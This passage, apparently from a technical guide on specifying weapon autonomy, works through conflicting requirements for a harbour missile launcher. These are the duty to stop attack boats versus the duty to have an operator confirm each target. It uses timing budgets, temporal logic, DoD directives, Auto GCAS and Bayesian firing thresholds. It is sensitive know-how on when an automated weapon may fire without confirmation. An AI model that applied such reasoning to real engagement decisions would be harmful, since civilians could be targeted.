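Timed trials with the link jammed would provide evidence on the duty to act, while fault analysis, fire tests and forgery attempts would provide it on the duty to withhold. Each design option would then get a separate rating for each duty, as in the Minuteman review.

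The physical barriers used on nuclear weapons would also work well on the harbour launcher. Engineers can put a switch in its firing circuit that stays open when damaged and closes only on a distinctive signal that no other program can generate. Because the launcher sits idle for most of the year, it can stay locked without getting in anybody's way. Rare use is harder on the people who operate it. The 1961 reviewers worried about officers for whom "the well done job is doing nothing", and a harbour operator may spend years watching fishing boats.

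The harbour defence has no equivalent of the unique signal, which works because the same engineers design the signal and the device that checks it. A nuclear crew can use a code to check that an order is genuine, but boats carry no code that shows whether they are hostile. A signed confirmation proves that the operator sent it, but the operator may still have selected a ferry as the target.

The 1968 limits don't carry over to that kind of mistake either. The classifier in the earlier example wrongly flagged one civilian boat in 100, which is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million limit, though the comparison is rough because one rate is per boat and the other per accident. Adding a switch to the firing circuit would not correct the classifier.

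Time is also an obstacle, because the boat leaves only 80 seconds to launch. A second operator at another site could vote within a few seconds, but there isn't time to wait hours for objections.

The United States also has hundreds of missiles, as well as submarines, so it can accept that a few will fail to launch. The duty to act applies to the force as a whole, while the duty to withhold applies to every weapon. The harbour has only one launcher, which has to meet both duties. A second launcher would allow stricter safeguards on each. If each launcher responded to a proper order 90% of the time and their failures were independent, at least one would respond 99% of the time. However, a jammer that reached both sites could stop both launchers at once.

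## Find requirements that cannot all be met

The "act" and "withhold" pair does not specify whether the commander has given a standing permission to fire. If the owners refuse to allow one, the harbour must again meet its two original requirements, to defend itself when communications fail and to have an operator confirm every target. These obviously conflict when the link is dead. Engineers must write both requirements precisely enough to do arithmetic with them to find the less obvious conflicts.

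Each requirement needs a condition, an action and a deadline. The team then searches for a situation in which two requirements apply and no behaviour would satisfy both.

| | Act independently | Verify first |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | An attack boat crosses the 6 km line | The system is about to launch at a boat |
| Action | Stop that boat | Obtain the operator's confirmation of that boat |
| Deadline | Within 100 seconds | Before the launch |

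### How many boats one operator can confirm

The system can't stop a boat without launching, and it can't launch without a confirmation. Suppose the software takes 15 seconds to classify the boats on the radar. Suppose too that the owners have bought a faster interceptor, which hits its target 10 seconds after the launch command instead of the 20 seconds assumed in the threat model. The time left for the operator is

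100 − 15 − 10 = 75 seconds.

At 20 seconds per confirmation, one operator can confirm three boats that arrive together, which takes 60 seconds. Four boats would take 80 seconds. The operator would confirm the fourth boat 95 seconds after detection, and the interceptor would hit it at 105 seconds, when the boat is 750 m from the harbour and 250 m inside the line. The system breaks one requirement or the other even though the operator is competent and every part performs as specified.

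The requirements therefore conflict from the fourth boat onward, or from the first if the link stays down. A short outage does no harm if the operator can catch up afterwards.

| Boats arriving together | Time to confirm them all | Longest outage that still leaves enough time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 seconds | 55 seconds |
| 2 | 40 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 3 | 60 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 4 | 80 seconds | None (already 5 seconds short) |

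These figures are evidence against the draft row of the authority table, which lets the launcher fire at unconfirmed boats after the link has been down for 5 seconds. With one boat approaching, the link could stay down for another 50 seconds and the operator would still have time to look at the boat.

Some of the assumptions matter more than others. With the slower interceptor, the operator has 65 seconds, which is still enough to confirm three boats. If the boats were as slow as the K3 Scout, there would be time to confirm seven. Spacing also matters a great deal. If a fourth boat crosses the line 5 seconds after the other three, the operator has just enough time to confirm all four. The enemy chooses the spacing, and 5 seconds is a gap of only 250 m.

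### The same conflict in logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about time that software can check. In the version below, G means "at every moment", F≤100 means "at some moment in the next 100 seconds", and the arrow means "if … then". Each statement is about one boat.

> Act: G (attack → F≤100 stopped)
>
> Verify: G (launch → confirmed)

The team also has to write down the relevant facts about the world. The system must launch within 90 seconds to stop a boat within 100 seconds. No confirmation can arrive while the link is down.

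Now suppose that a boat crosses the 6 km line and the link stays down for the next 90 seconds:

> attack ∧ G≤90 ¬link

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The first requirement now forces a launch within 90 seconds, and the second forbids one, because no confirmation can have arrived.

A simple consistency check would miss this conflict because it only tests whether the requirements can ever be true together. Both are true on a day when nobody attacks and the system doesn't launch.

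### Boundary conditions

A situation like the 90-second outage is called a boundary condition. The term comes from goal-oriented requirements engineering, in which a team derives detailed requirements from high-level goals. *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998) sets out a framework for the kinds of inconsistency that arise when goals come from different people.

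A boundary condition must pass three tests. First, the requirements can't all hold in that situation, given the facts about the world. Second, dropping any one of them removes the contradiction. Third, the condition must describe more than the fact that the requirements fail, a restriction that *ACoRe* (2023) states explicitly. The 90-second outage passes all three. Dropping the duty to act would let the launcher hold fire, and dropping the duty to verify would let it launch.

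*Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021) describes the usual textbook case, a mine pump. The pump must be on when the water is high and off when there is methane in the mine. Both requirements can't be met when there is high water and methane at the same time, and this situation is called a boundary condition. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) uses the same pump to show that one conflict can have several boundary conditions, so a team shouldn't stop at the first one it finds.

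The harbour's requirements conflict in at least one other case, which the timing calculation would not reveal. Suppose a single attack boat approaches while the link is working, but the operator mistakes the boat for a fishing boat and refuses to confirm it. The system can't both obey the operator and stop the boat. The owners may well decide to accept this case, since the ability to refuse is part of the reason for having an operator, but their specification currently requires the system to do both.

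Once a team has found the conflicts, it follows the sequence in *ACoRe*, assessing them by likelihood and severity and then resolving them. Likelihood is a reasonable way to assess the risk that an operator misidentifies a boat, but a poor way to assess jamming, because the harbour team has already decided to assume that jamming will happen.

### When it is already too late

When four boats cross the 6 km line together, the system has not yet broken a requirement, and more than a minute will pass before it does, but it can no longer avoid breaking one. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski call a set of requirements "real-time inconsistent" if some sequence of events obeys all of them so far but cannot continue without violating at least one.

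Post and Hoenicke (2012), in *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, give an example about infrared lamps in a car:

- If a test signal is on, the lamps come on within 10 seconds.
- If a test signal is on, the lamps then stay off for at least 6 seconds.

If a two-second test starts at second 4, the lamps must stay off until second 12 and come on by second 14, which is possible. A six-second test would require them to stay off until second 16 but still come on by second 14, which is impossible. A tester who ran only short tests would never see this conflict.

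Engineers can remove such a conflict by adding a requirement that rules out the sequence of inputs that causes it. This works if they control the inputs. For the harbour, they could add "no more than three boats shall attack at once". The software would then find no conflict, but the enemy could still send more boats. When a check finds no conflicts, a reviewer should therefore ask which assumptions the result depends on.

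Realizability checking deals with this more directly, because engineers must state what the system does and doesn't control. A set of requirements is realizable if someone could build a system that always meets them, whatever its surroundings do. In the harbour example, the boats and the link are inputs, and the launch is an output. If someone entered the link as an output by mistake, the checker could miss the conflict, because it would treat keeping the link up as something the system can do.

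In *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, Pressburger, Katis and colleagues applied this check to a NASA concept aircraft that cruises on its wings and lands on its rotors. They required it to go from wing-borne flight at 120 knots to rotor-borne flight in 10 time steps, changing speed by no more than 10 knots per step. No system could meet both requirements, because slowing to 20 knots takes all 10 steps and changing mode takes one more. Allowing 11 steps made the requirements realizable. The harbour's limit of three boats comes from a similar calculation.

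### What the checks found in industry

Most of the industrial evidence comes from Bosch, the German car-parts maker. Post and Hoenicke checked the requirements for 16 car components, each with 9 to 81 requirements. Their software ran out of memory on two. The other 14 all passed the simple consistency check, but seven of them were real-time inconsistent. People had already reviewed the requirements extensively, and had apparently caught the plain contradictions but missed the ones that depend on timing.

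Three of the seven specifications with conflicts had only 9 or 10 requirements. To repair one set of ten, the engineers deleted two requirements, changed five and added seven. Some repairs took up to ten rounds because the check kept finding another problem after the engineers thought they had fixed one. Translating each requirement into a checkable form took two to three minutes, mostly spent working out what the original meant.

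In *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* (2019), Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues checked ten Bosch device specifications, each with between 26 and 701 requirements, and found real-time inconsistencies in eight. Of about 310 findings, 100 were major issues, although people had reviewed the requirements by hand several times. The company had not yet classified the remaining findings, which came from requirements that newer ones had already replaced. The largest specification had no inconsistencies. The one with 100 requirements had 109, so one bad requirement can probably appear in many findings.

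This software may report no conflict even when one exists. To keep the search manageable, it checked timed requirements only two at a time, along with any untimed rules. The harbour's four-boat conflict depends on the deadline and the times for classification, confirmation and launch together, so a search through pairs could miss it.

Both studies come from the people who built the tools, with a co-author at Bosch, and both cover only cars. They are good evidence that manual review misses timing conflicts, but they don't show how often those conflicts involve a duty to act and a duty to check.

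A closer match comes from a robot that helps people get dressed. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) took 146 requirements from a hazard analysis and rewrote them in FRET, a NASA tool that turns restricted English into temporal logic. After they merged duplicates, 117 remained. Of these, 44 required the robot to do something "immediately" and 38 required it to do one thing "before" another.

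The checker found a conflict between those two kinds. When a spoken command is ambiguous or risky, the robot must confirm it immediately. When the command is incomplete or the room is noisy, the robot must use several ways of communicating before it confirms. A mumbled, risky command in a noisy room triggers both requirements. The researchers proposed a new wording and repeated the check, but did not report the result.

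They also checked each category of requirement separately, such as safety or human authority. In the harbour, "stop the boat" might be filed under safety and "the operator confirms" under authority, so the check would never compare them. The checker failed or ran out of time on some groups, and it ignored probabilities, so it could not have examined a requirement to stop 95% of boats. The exercise did expose vague wording. With a specialist's help, the researchers had to change "timely" to 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another.

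### What language models add

A language model can read requirements as written, without anyone first translating them into logic. *ConInstruct* (2025) tested whether models notice conflicting constraints in users' instructions. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 84.9%, compared with 49.4% for random guessing. Its results ranged from 75.1% to 91.9% depending on the kind of conflict, and models with fewer than 7 billion parameters missed more conflicts. The tested models are now old, and everyday instructions are simpler than a weapon's specification.

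*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) examines whether a model's internal activity shows that it is reading contradictory text. For most kinds of conflict, this activity distinguished contradictory from consistent text with a score above 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study tested conflicting passages of information rather than conflicting requirements, and a model can register a contradiction internally and still answer as though there were none.

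False alarms are a practical problem when engineers compare requirements in pairs. A specification with 701 requirements contains 245,350 pairs. If a model wrongly flagged 1% of them, engineers would have to read about 2,450 false alarms. A team that compared only pairs could also miss the four-boat conflict, as with the Bosch software.

A model is probably more useful for suggesting situations to test, such as "the operator is on the line but refuses" or "the boats arrive in two groups". The team can then use arithmetic or a logic checker to determine whether the requirements really conflict in each situation.

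### Two firing rules in the Pentagon's guide

The same search works on published guidance. The Department of Defense's 2021 safety guide for uncrewed systems has one rule about who consents to firing and another about the messages that make a weapon fire.

Under the consent rule, a weapon should fire only with a human's consent, or with the consent of a control entity together with "preconfigured criteria established or verified by the operator". The control entity can be software, and the criteria can include a place, a time or an event. Under the message rule, firing should require two separate messages, one to arm and one to fire, each caused by its own action. The guide adds that "both messages should not originate within the UxS [uncrewed system] launching platform".

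Suppose an armed drone boat with its control software on board is patrolling outside the harbour. It loses contact, then finds a target that meets the operator's criteria. The consent rule allows it to fire, but the message rule requires at least one message from elsewhere, and none can arrive. The message rule could also be read more strictly, to mean that neither message may come from the boat.

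There are several ways to reconcile the rules:

- **Arm early.** The operator sends the arm message before the drone loses contact, and the software on board sends the fire message. The guide gives some support to this, because it says the launch sequence can count as authorisation to fire. But it also advises loading and energising weapons as late as possible, and this drone would spend its whole patrol armed. The solution also fails if both messages must come from outside.
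- **Move the software.** A computer in a building on shore can send both messages to the harbour's launcher by cable, even when the operator's radio link is down. This meets the strictest reading, but nobody has looked at the boat. If both messages follow from the same mistaken radar track, the second adds no check on the target.
- **Give each rule its own purpose.** The consent rule is about who may decide, and the message rule appears in the guide's advice on preventing unintended firing. That explains how the two came to be written separately, but the drone still has to follow both at once.
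- **Record an exception.** The guide's rules are recommendations. A programme can depart from one if it documents the engineering reasons and the official responsible for accepting the risk approves.

For a drone, the most natural reading seems to be that it can be armed early. If every shot needed a new message from outside, an uncrewed vehicle that carries its own control software could never use the consent rule's second option while out of contact. For the harbour, moving the software is easier. In both cases the reviewers should record which reading they chose, because a supplier could reasonably have chosen another.

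The draft row of the authority table conflicts more seriously with the guide's advice on lost communications. If contact fails unexpectedly, the weapon should not select and engage targets that an operator has not already selected. Earlier confirmations should expire. A boat that nobody has confirmed would qualify only if "any fast boat in the closed channel" counts as the operator's selection. The owners can't easily argue that jamming is expected because the threat model predicts it. The guide contrasts unexpected losses of contact with planned ones, and nobody on the harbour's side plans the jamming. The draft row would probably need a documented exception.

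The guide also says AI must not control the systems that fire the weapon, and its definition of AI includes software that recognises patterns. The harbour's classifier could label a boat, but conventional software would have to send the firing messages. If that software simply fired whenever the classifier reported an attack craft, a reviewer could fairly object that the AI still controlled the firing.

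Finally, the guide tells designers to put the system into a "safe state" after an unexpected loss of contact, but it defines the term in two ways. The main text defines it as a state with acceptable risk for the current mode and surroundings, which can include being armed and engaging a target. The glossary defines it as a state in which the system can do no harm to humans or other entities. An engineer could let the launcher keep defending the harbour under the first definition, but would have to make it hold fire under the second.

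### Where to look in a project's documents

Conflicts are often between requirements in different documents, which different people write and approve. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, requires that a set of requirements contain no contradictions and not conflict with other requirements, according to *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024). A harbour team can start with five kinds of document.

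| Document | What to compare | Example in the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Timing budget | The sum of every team's figures against the deadline | Each team adds a 5-second margin, and the operator can now confirm only two boats |
| Mode table | Combinations of modes, as well as each mode alone | There is a row for "link down" and a row for "under attack", but none for both |
| Interface documents | What each side assumes when no message arrives | The launcher treats silence as "hold", and the command software treats it as "permission active" |
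| Test plan | The expected result when two requirements apply together | Nobody can say what a pass would look like with four boats and one operator |
| Contracts | What each supplier has to achieve to be paid | One supplier earns a bonus for interceptions, and another for zero unconfirmed launches |

The timing budget needs rechecking whenever someone adds a safeguard. Stopping three boats in 75 seconds allows 25 seconds for each, and each now takes 20. If the operator has to send separate arm and fire messages, the second message can add at most 5 seconds per boat, or the third boat gets through.

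Mode tables are often incomplete. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues describe how they formalised 14 requirements for an aircraft engine controller and ended up with 42. The original 14 named two modes, normal running and preventing a stall or surge, but did not specify when to switch between them. Pressburger and colleagues found a related gap in their first draft for the NASA aircraft. They had specified when it should change mode, but not that it should otherwise stay in its current mode. The requirements therefore allowed it to jump straight from wing-borne to rotor-borne flight.

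The test plan is the easiest place to start because it needs no special software. A tester picks two requirements, invents a situation that triggers both and tries to write down the expected result. For the harbour, the tester might write "four boats, link working, one operator" and ask the two teams what should happen to the fourth boat. If the launcher team answers "intercept it" and the command team answers "wait for confirmation", the tester has found the conflict before anyone builds a launcher.

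## Settle the conflict and choose the default

One operator can confirm three attack boats in time but not four, and none while the link is dead. Before the harbour's owners decide which duty should give way, they can find out how much of the conflict money would remove. A buried cable to the operator would defeat a radio jammer. A radar that detected boats at 8 km would allow

(8,000 m − 1,000 m) ÷ 50 m/s = 140 seconds

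instead of 100, and one operator could then confirm five boats. A second operator would double that.

The enemy can still cut the cable or send more boats, so the owners also need a rule for whatever conflict remains.

### Six remedies and their weak points

| Remedy | In the harbour | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked requirements | Holding fire outranks stopping the boat | The lower duty can give way without disaster | The enemy jams the link, and the lower duty gives way every time |
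| Approval in advance | The commander permits launches in a closed channel for ten minutes | She can foresee who will be there | A ferry diverts into the channel after she has approved |
| Veto period | The launcher displays its target and fires unless somebody objects | Somebody can see the boat and has time to object | Nobody can object over a dead link |
| Second independent check | Radar and camera must both classify the boat as hostile | The two make different mistakes | One disguise fools both |
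| Run-time monitor | Simple code blocks any launch outside the authority limits | Sensors can measure the dangerous condition | The launch is within the limits, but the boat is a ferry |
| Safe state | The launcher locks when contact fails | Doing nothing is safe | An attack is under way |

A veto period gives the operator no extra time. If four boats approach, the operator still examines three, but the launcher then fires at the fourth without the operator having examined it. Under the confirmation rule, the fourth boat gets through. The six-hour delay on a lone Minuteman crew is also a veto period, but it gives the other crews hours to object. If the harbour's link is dead, the launcher receives no veto whatever the operator thinks, so a veto period on its own allows it to fire.

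A run-time monitor is a simple program that watches a complex one and overrides it at a fixed boundary. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes a related safeguard for light aircraft. The collision-avoidance software sends commands to a separate autopilot, which turns and climbs only at its normal rates, whatever the command. A single fault in the software therefore can't move the flight controls to their limits. The precaution seems wise, since the paper's 53 test flights exposed critical deficiencies in the experimental software.

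The harbour's monitor could block any launch outside the closed channel and any third interceptor, but it could not determine whether a boat inside the channel was hostile, which is the judgement most likely to be wrong.

Withdrawing to a safe state suits a machine that can stop without hurting anyone. Locking a launcher keeps passing boats safe but leaves people on the quay in danger for as long as it cannot fire. The owners can reduce that danger by adding steps that harm nobody, such as sounding the alarm and clearing the quays.

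### Ranked requirements in a fighter jet

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. It compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the jet upright, pulls into a 5-g climb and then returns control.

Its designers had a version of the harbour's problem. The system has to act when the pilot is unconscious, and it has to leave alone a pilot who is flying low on purpose. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists its three requirements in order of priority:

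1. **Do no harm.** The system shall not put the aircraft or the pilot in a dangerous situation.
2. **Do not interfere.** The system shall let the pilot fly low, fight and keep close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.** The system shall steer the aircraft away from the ground.

Preventing collisions is the ground collision avoidance system's lowest priority, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an open-source version, explains this order. Doing no harm comes first, so the software switches itself off if it can't verify the orientation sensors' readings, because a pull-up based on a false reading could fly the aircraft into the ground. Non-interference comes second because pilots turn off systems that keep interrupting them. LeClair and colleagues likewise report that pilots often ignore or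 disable civilian terrain warnings when too many are false.

The system has a good record even though collision avoidance ranks last among its priorities. Its developer, Lockheed Martin, credits it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. That count may be out of date, because the same totals appear on Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page, which still describes a June 2019 introduction on the F-35 as a plan. The developmental tests, which finished in 2010, included 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is about to begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft.

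The ranking works partly because the designers had already made the conflict small. A fighter can climb so hard that the system can wait until almost any pilot who meant to pull up would have done so. LeClair and colleagues note that a harder pull-up allows a later activation, and so fewer unwanted ones. The harbour's faster interceptor has the same effect, because each second saved in flight gives the operator another second to answer.

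The harbour can't simply copy this order of priorities, though. When Auto GCAS switches itself off, the pilot is still flying, and nearly always flying well. When the harbour's launcher holds fire because the link is dead, nobody else is there to stop the boat. Attackers can also disguise a boat to deceive the harbour's system, a problem Auto GCAS doesn't have with terrain.

A strict ranking that put "do no harm" above everything would also keep the system from ever acting, because every automatic pull-up has some chance of causing an accident. LeClair and colleagues accept this and propose certifying Auto GCAS even with a small probability that it will cause a collision. They borrow the "risk ratio" from airliner collision-avoidance systems, and weigh the danger the system adds against the deaths it prevents. A ranking therefore needs numbers, and the harbour's owners need to set a number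 for how sure the system must be before it fires.

### How sure is sure enough

Let p be the probability that a boat is hostile, given all the sensor data. Let W be the loss from engaging a boat that isn't hostile, and M the loss from missing one that is. Correct decisions carry no loss in this simple version.

If the system fires, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected loss is (1 − p) × W. If it holds fire, the expected loss is p × M. Firing is better when

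(1 − p) × W < p × M, which rearranges to p > W ÷ (W + M).

The harbour's owners might judge that hitting a boat full of civilians is 50 times as bad as letting one attack boat through. Then W = 50M, and the threshold is

50 ÷ 51 = 0.980.

The interceptor's accuracy does not affect the threshold if a missed shot harms nobody. An interceptor that hits half the time halves both the benefit of firing at an attack boat and the danger to a ferry. A shortage of interceptors does raise the threshold, because a wasted one may leave the next attack boat unopposed.

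To find p, suppose that during an alert, with the channel closed, one radar track in 20 is hostile. The classifier correctly flags 99% of hostile boats and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The calculation is easiest if we imagine 2,000 tracks.

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Chance that a flagged boat is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks | 100 | 1,900 | |
| Flagged by the classifier | 99 | 19 | 99 ÷ 118 = 0.839 |
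| Flagged by a second, independent check as well | 98.01 | 0.19 | 98.01 ÷ 98.20 = 0.998 |

One positive result gives only 84% confidence, which is below the 98% threshold, so the system should withhold fire. A second positive result from an equally accurate check raises confidence to 99.8% if the two checks' errors are unrelated, and the system should then fire.

The result depends on closing the channel. The earlier example of a year's ordinary traffic had one attack craft for every 10,000 civilian boats. At those odds, two positive checks would leave the probability that a boat was hostile just under one half. A third independent positive check would be needed to pass the threshold, and would raise the probability to 0.990.

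Whether to fire also depends on the weather. If fog raised each check's false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%, two positive results would give a probability of only 0.954, and the launcher should hold fire. Any permission based on these calculations therefore has to end when visibility drops below the range in which the owners tested the sensors.

### One deception can fool both checks

The jump from 0.839 to 0.998 comes entirely from the assumption that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Suppose an enemy wants the harbour to sink a ferry. He finds a way to make a civilian boat look like an attack craft to the camera and the radar at once, perhaps by towing a reflector and a painted screen behind it. If every boat that fools the first check also fools the second, all 19 false alarms survive. The probability is then

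98.01 ÷ (98.01 + 19) = 0.838,

and the second check has added nothing.

The checks can share some mistakes and still be useful. With W = 50M, the system may fire as long as the second check passes no more than about one in ten of the first check's false alarms. Engineers can estimate the actual fraction by trying disguises against both sensors together, but not from separate test reports on the camera and the radar.

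Two checks of the same picture share nearly all their mistakes. A second classifier trained on the same images is likely to misidentify the same boats, and so is an operator who sees only the first classifier's label. It would be harder to fool both the radar and a thermal camera, or both the radar and a harbour master who is called and asked whether anyone has a boat in the channel.

The second check also makes it easier for an attack boat to hide. If both checks must be positive before the launcher fires, the enemy has to fool only one of them. Even without disguise, the two checks together recognise only 98 of every 100 attack boats.

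### Who decides what a mistake costs

An engineer who changed W from 50M to 5M would lower the threshold to 0.833. The single classifier's 0.839 would then exceed the threshold, and the launcher could fire on that classifier's output alone. The sensors and software would be the same as before, and the change would look like a small parameter adjustment in the design documents.

The owners don't have to agree that the right figure is exactly 50. One positive result gives odds of 99 to 19, or about 5 to 1, that the boat is hostile, and two independent positive results give odds of about 516 to 1. So the owners have to decide whether a wrong engagement is less than 5 times as bad as a missed one, more than 516 times as bad, or somewhere in between. Anywhere in between, the launcher needs both checks.

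The comparison will still be uncomfortable, because it weighs the lives of people on a ferry against those of people on a quay and affects fishermen who have no vote in the design review. The losses also change from hour to hour. If the alarm clears the quays and cuts M to a tenth of its value, W becomes 500M and the threshold rises to 0.998, which two checks barely reach.

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons places some of this responsibility above the engineers. It requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability." Before formal development, the three officials who conduct the senior review must also verify that the system's design and the plan for using it account for risks to non-targets. Engineers supply the sensor figures and show what each value of W and M would lead to, but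 the commander and the officials above her choose the values and sign for them.

An owner who refuses to state W and M still sets them indirectly through any rule that says when to fire. For example, an owner whose rule is to fire on one positive result from the classifier is treating a wrong engagement as at most about 5 times as bad as a missed one. Some people will object to putting a number on a wrongful killing, and they are right that the formula can't make a shot lawful. The directive separately requires everyone who authorises or operates these weapons to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, which may forbid a shot that passes the threshold.

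The calculation can also favour acting. In the earlier example of an AI agent that can disconnect parts of an electricity grid, suppose the collapse of the whole grid would be four times as bad as a needless local blackout. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2, so the agent should disconnect the district if it is at least 20% sure that the grid is about to fail. If the district included a hospital without a generator, a needless blackout would be worse, and the default could easily become leaving the district connected.

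### The clause that dropped out of the US directive

The first US directive on autonomous weapons, issued by the Department of Defense in 2012, set a lost-link default for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications degraded or failed, the weapon was not to "autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version contains no such clause.

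The clause was narrower than it sounds. It would have covered an armed drone boat on patrol but probably not a launcher bolted to a quay, and it didn't apply to weapons classed as autonomous. A weapon outside the clause could still go to senior review, so the clause was partly a condition for skipping that review.

Another provision preserves much of its effect. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon can skip senior review only if its makers do not intend it to work autonomously in any mode. A drone boat designed to hunt for its own targets when the link drops has such a mode, so it needs senior review unless it qualifies for one of the exemptions for operator-supervised defence or non-lethal force.

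The word "intend" leaves a gap for software faults. The 2012 clause governed how the weapon was designed, so a drone that picked a new target because of a software fault would have broken it, whatever its makers intended. The 2023 text deals with that fault through its general rules on minimising failures, which name degraded communications as one possible cause. A tester could turn the 2012 clause into a trial in an afternoon by cutting the link, offering the drone a new target and seeing whether it attacks, but would have to work out what to try under the general rules.

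The 2023 directive requires a weapon to stop or ask when it can't keep to the intended time and area. Whether the launcher must stop firing during an outage therefore depends on what the commander intended, so the directive doesn't settle the harbour's default and the owners have to write their own.

Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch compared the two editions and objected to several changes, including the removal of references to "control", but did not mention the lost-communications clause. The Pentagon's 2021 safety guide still recommends almost the same thing that the old clause required.

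The gap matters more for weapons that can operate fully autonomously. Tan points out that some of these are kept semi-autonomous only by doctrine and policy. Their lost-link default may be a setting that someone can change the night before a mission.

The directive's next edition could change the position again. The White House has ordered yearly reviews, which are the directive's first fixed revision cycle, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes. In June 2026, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Defense Secretary with concerns about a rapid update, asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, compresses testing or curtails human judgement over the use of force. If the harbour's specification said only "comply with the directive", its lost-link default could change every year without anyone at the harbour deciding to change it.

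### When an operator's approval is a real check

While the link works, the operator is the harbour's second check, and the same arithmetic applies. If the operator rejects 99% of the classifier's false alarms, a confirmed boat is hostile with probability 0.998. If the operator accepts half of them, the probability is about 0.91, which is too low to justify firing. With W = 50M, the operator has to reject about 90% of the false alarms.

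Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Experiments suggest that a standard of nine in ten is hard to meet.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 558 people in total. Participants had to remember which briefly shown images were enemies, then decide whether to fire on one of the images. After they chose, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

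In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

Automation bias also affects professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

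People can also make the opposite mistake and miss what the machine doesn't point out. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students monitored a simulated flight. When an automated aid failed to report certain events, the students using it responded correctly to only 59% of them, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. A harbour operator who looks up only when the classifier raises an alert could miss an attack boat in the same way.

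None of these experiments tested trained weapon crews in danger, and the first used a task designed to be hard to do from memory. It is also sensible to change your mind when a usually reliable adviser disagrees. But confirmation is useful only when the adviser is wrong, and people did badly in those cases.

Making the operator decide before seeing the classifier's label may not be enough by itself, since the people in Holbrook's experiments had already decided when the robot spoke. It is probably better to give the operator different evidence from the software's. An operator who sees the raw camera picture while the software works from radar can notice children on deck, and one with a telephone can learn that the sailing club moved its regatta.

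The 2023 directive calls for displays that trained operators can readily understand and that show which actions are theirs and which are the system's. Good displays help, but an operator is unlikely to reject a label when the labels have been right all month and the operator has 20 seconds per boat and no other source of information.

The best evidence against relying on people when time is short comes from the same fighter jets. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed Auto GCAS in 2003, after the Air Force had halted the programme. As Shapiro recounts, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults. An approval step could not have saved a student pilot who later passed out in a tight turn. The system pulled his jet up when he was less than four seconds from the ground.

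But Auto GCAS needs only a map and the jet's position to determine whether the jet's path meets the ground. Whether a fast boat is hostile depends on who sent it and why, which radar can't measure but a person may know something about, given time. Time pressure is therefore a good argument for automating the parts of the decision that sensors measure well, such as whether an interceptor can still reach the boat, but a weaker one for automating the judgement that the boat is an enemy. Human control doesn't guarantee good judgement either, since the Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 had crews at the controls.

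### A default for the harbour

The draft row of the authority table lets the launcher fire at an unconfirmed boat after five seconds without contact, based on the boat's speed and heading. The calculations above suggest a stricter rule with a longer wait.

With the faster interceptor, the last useful launch is 90 seconds after detection. Launching at 80 seconds leaves ten seconds to see whether the first shot has hit and, if it missed, to launch another. The operator loses ten seconds but still has 65 after the software has classified the boats, enough to confirm three of them.

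> While time remains, the system shall ask the operator about each boat and shall not launch at any boat that the operator rejects. If the operator has not answered 80 seconds after detection, the system shall launch only if the commander's standing permission is in force, the boat is inside the closed channel, and two independent checks both classify it as hostile. Otherwise, the system shall hold fire, sound the alarm and keep asking.

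The rule combines most of the remedies in the table. The commander approves in advance, the operator can veto while the link works, two checks replace the missing confirmation, and a simple monitor enforces the channel and the limit of two interceptors. Holding fire takes priority whenever the evidence is insufficient.

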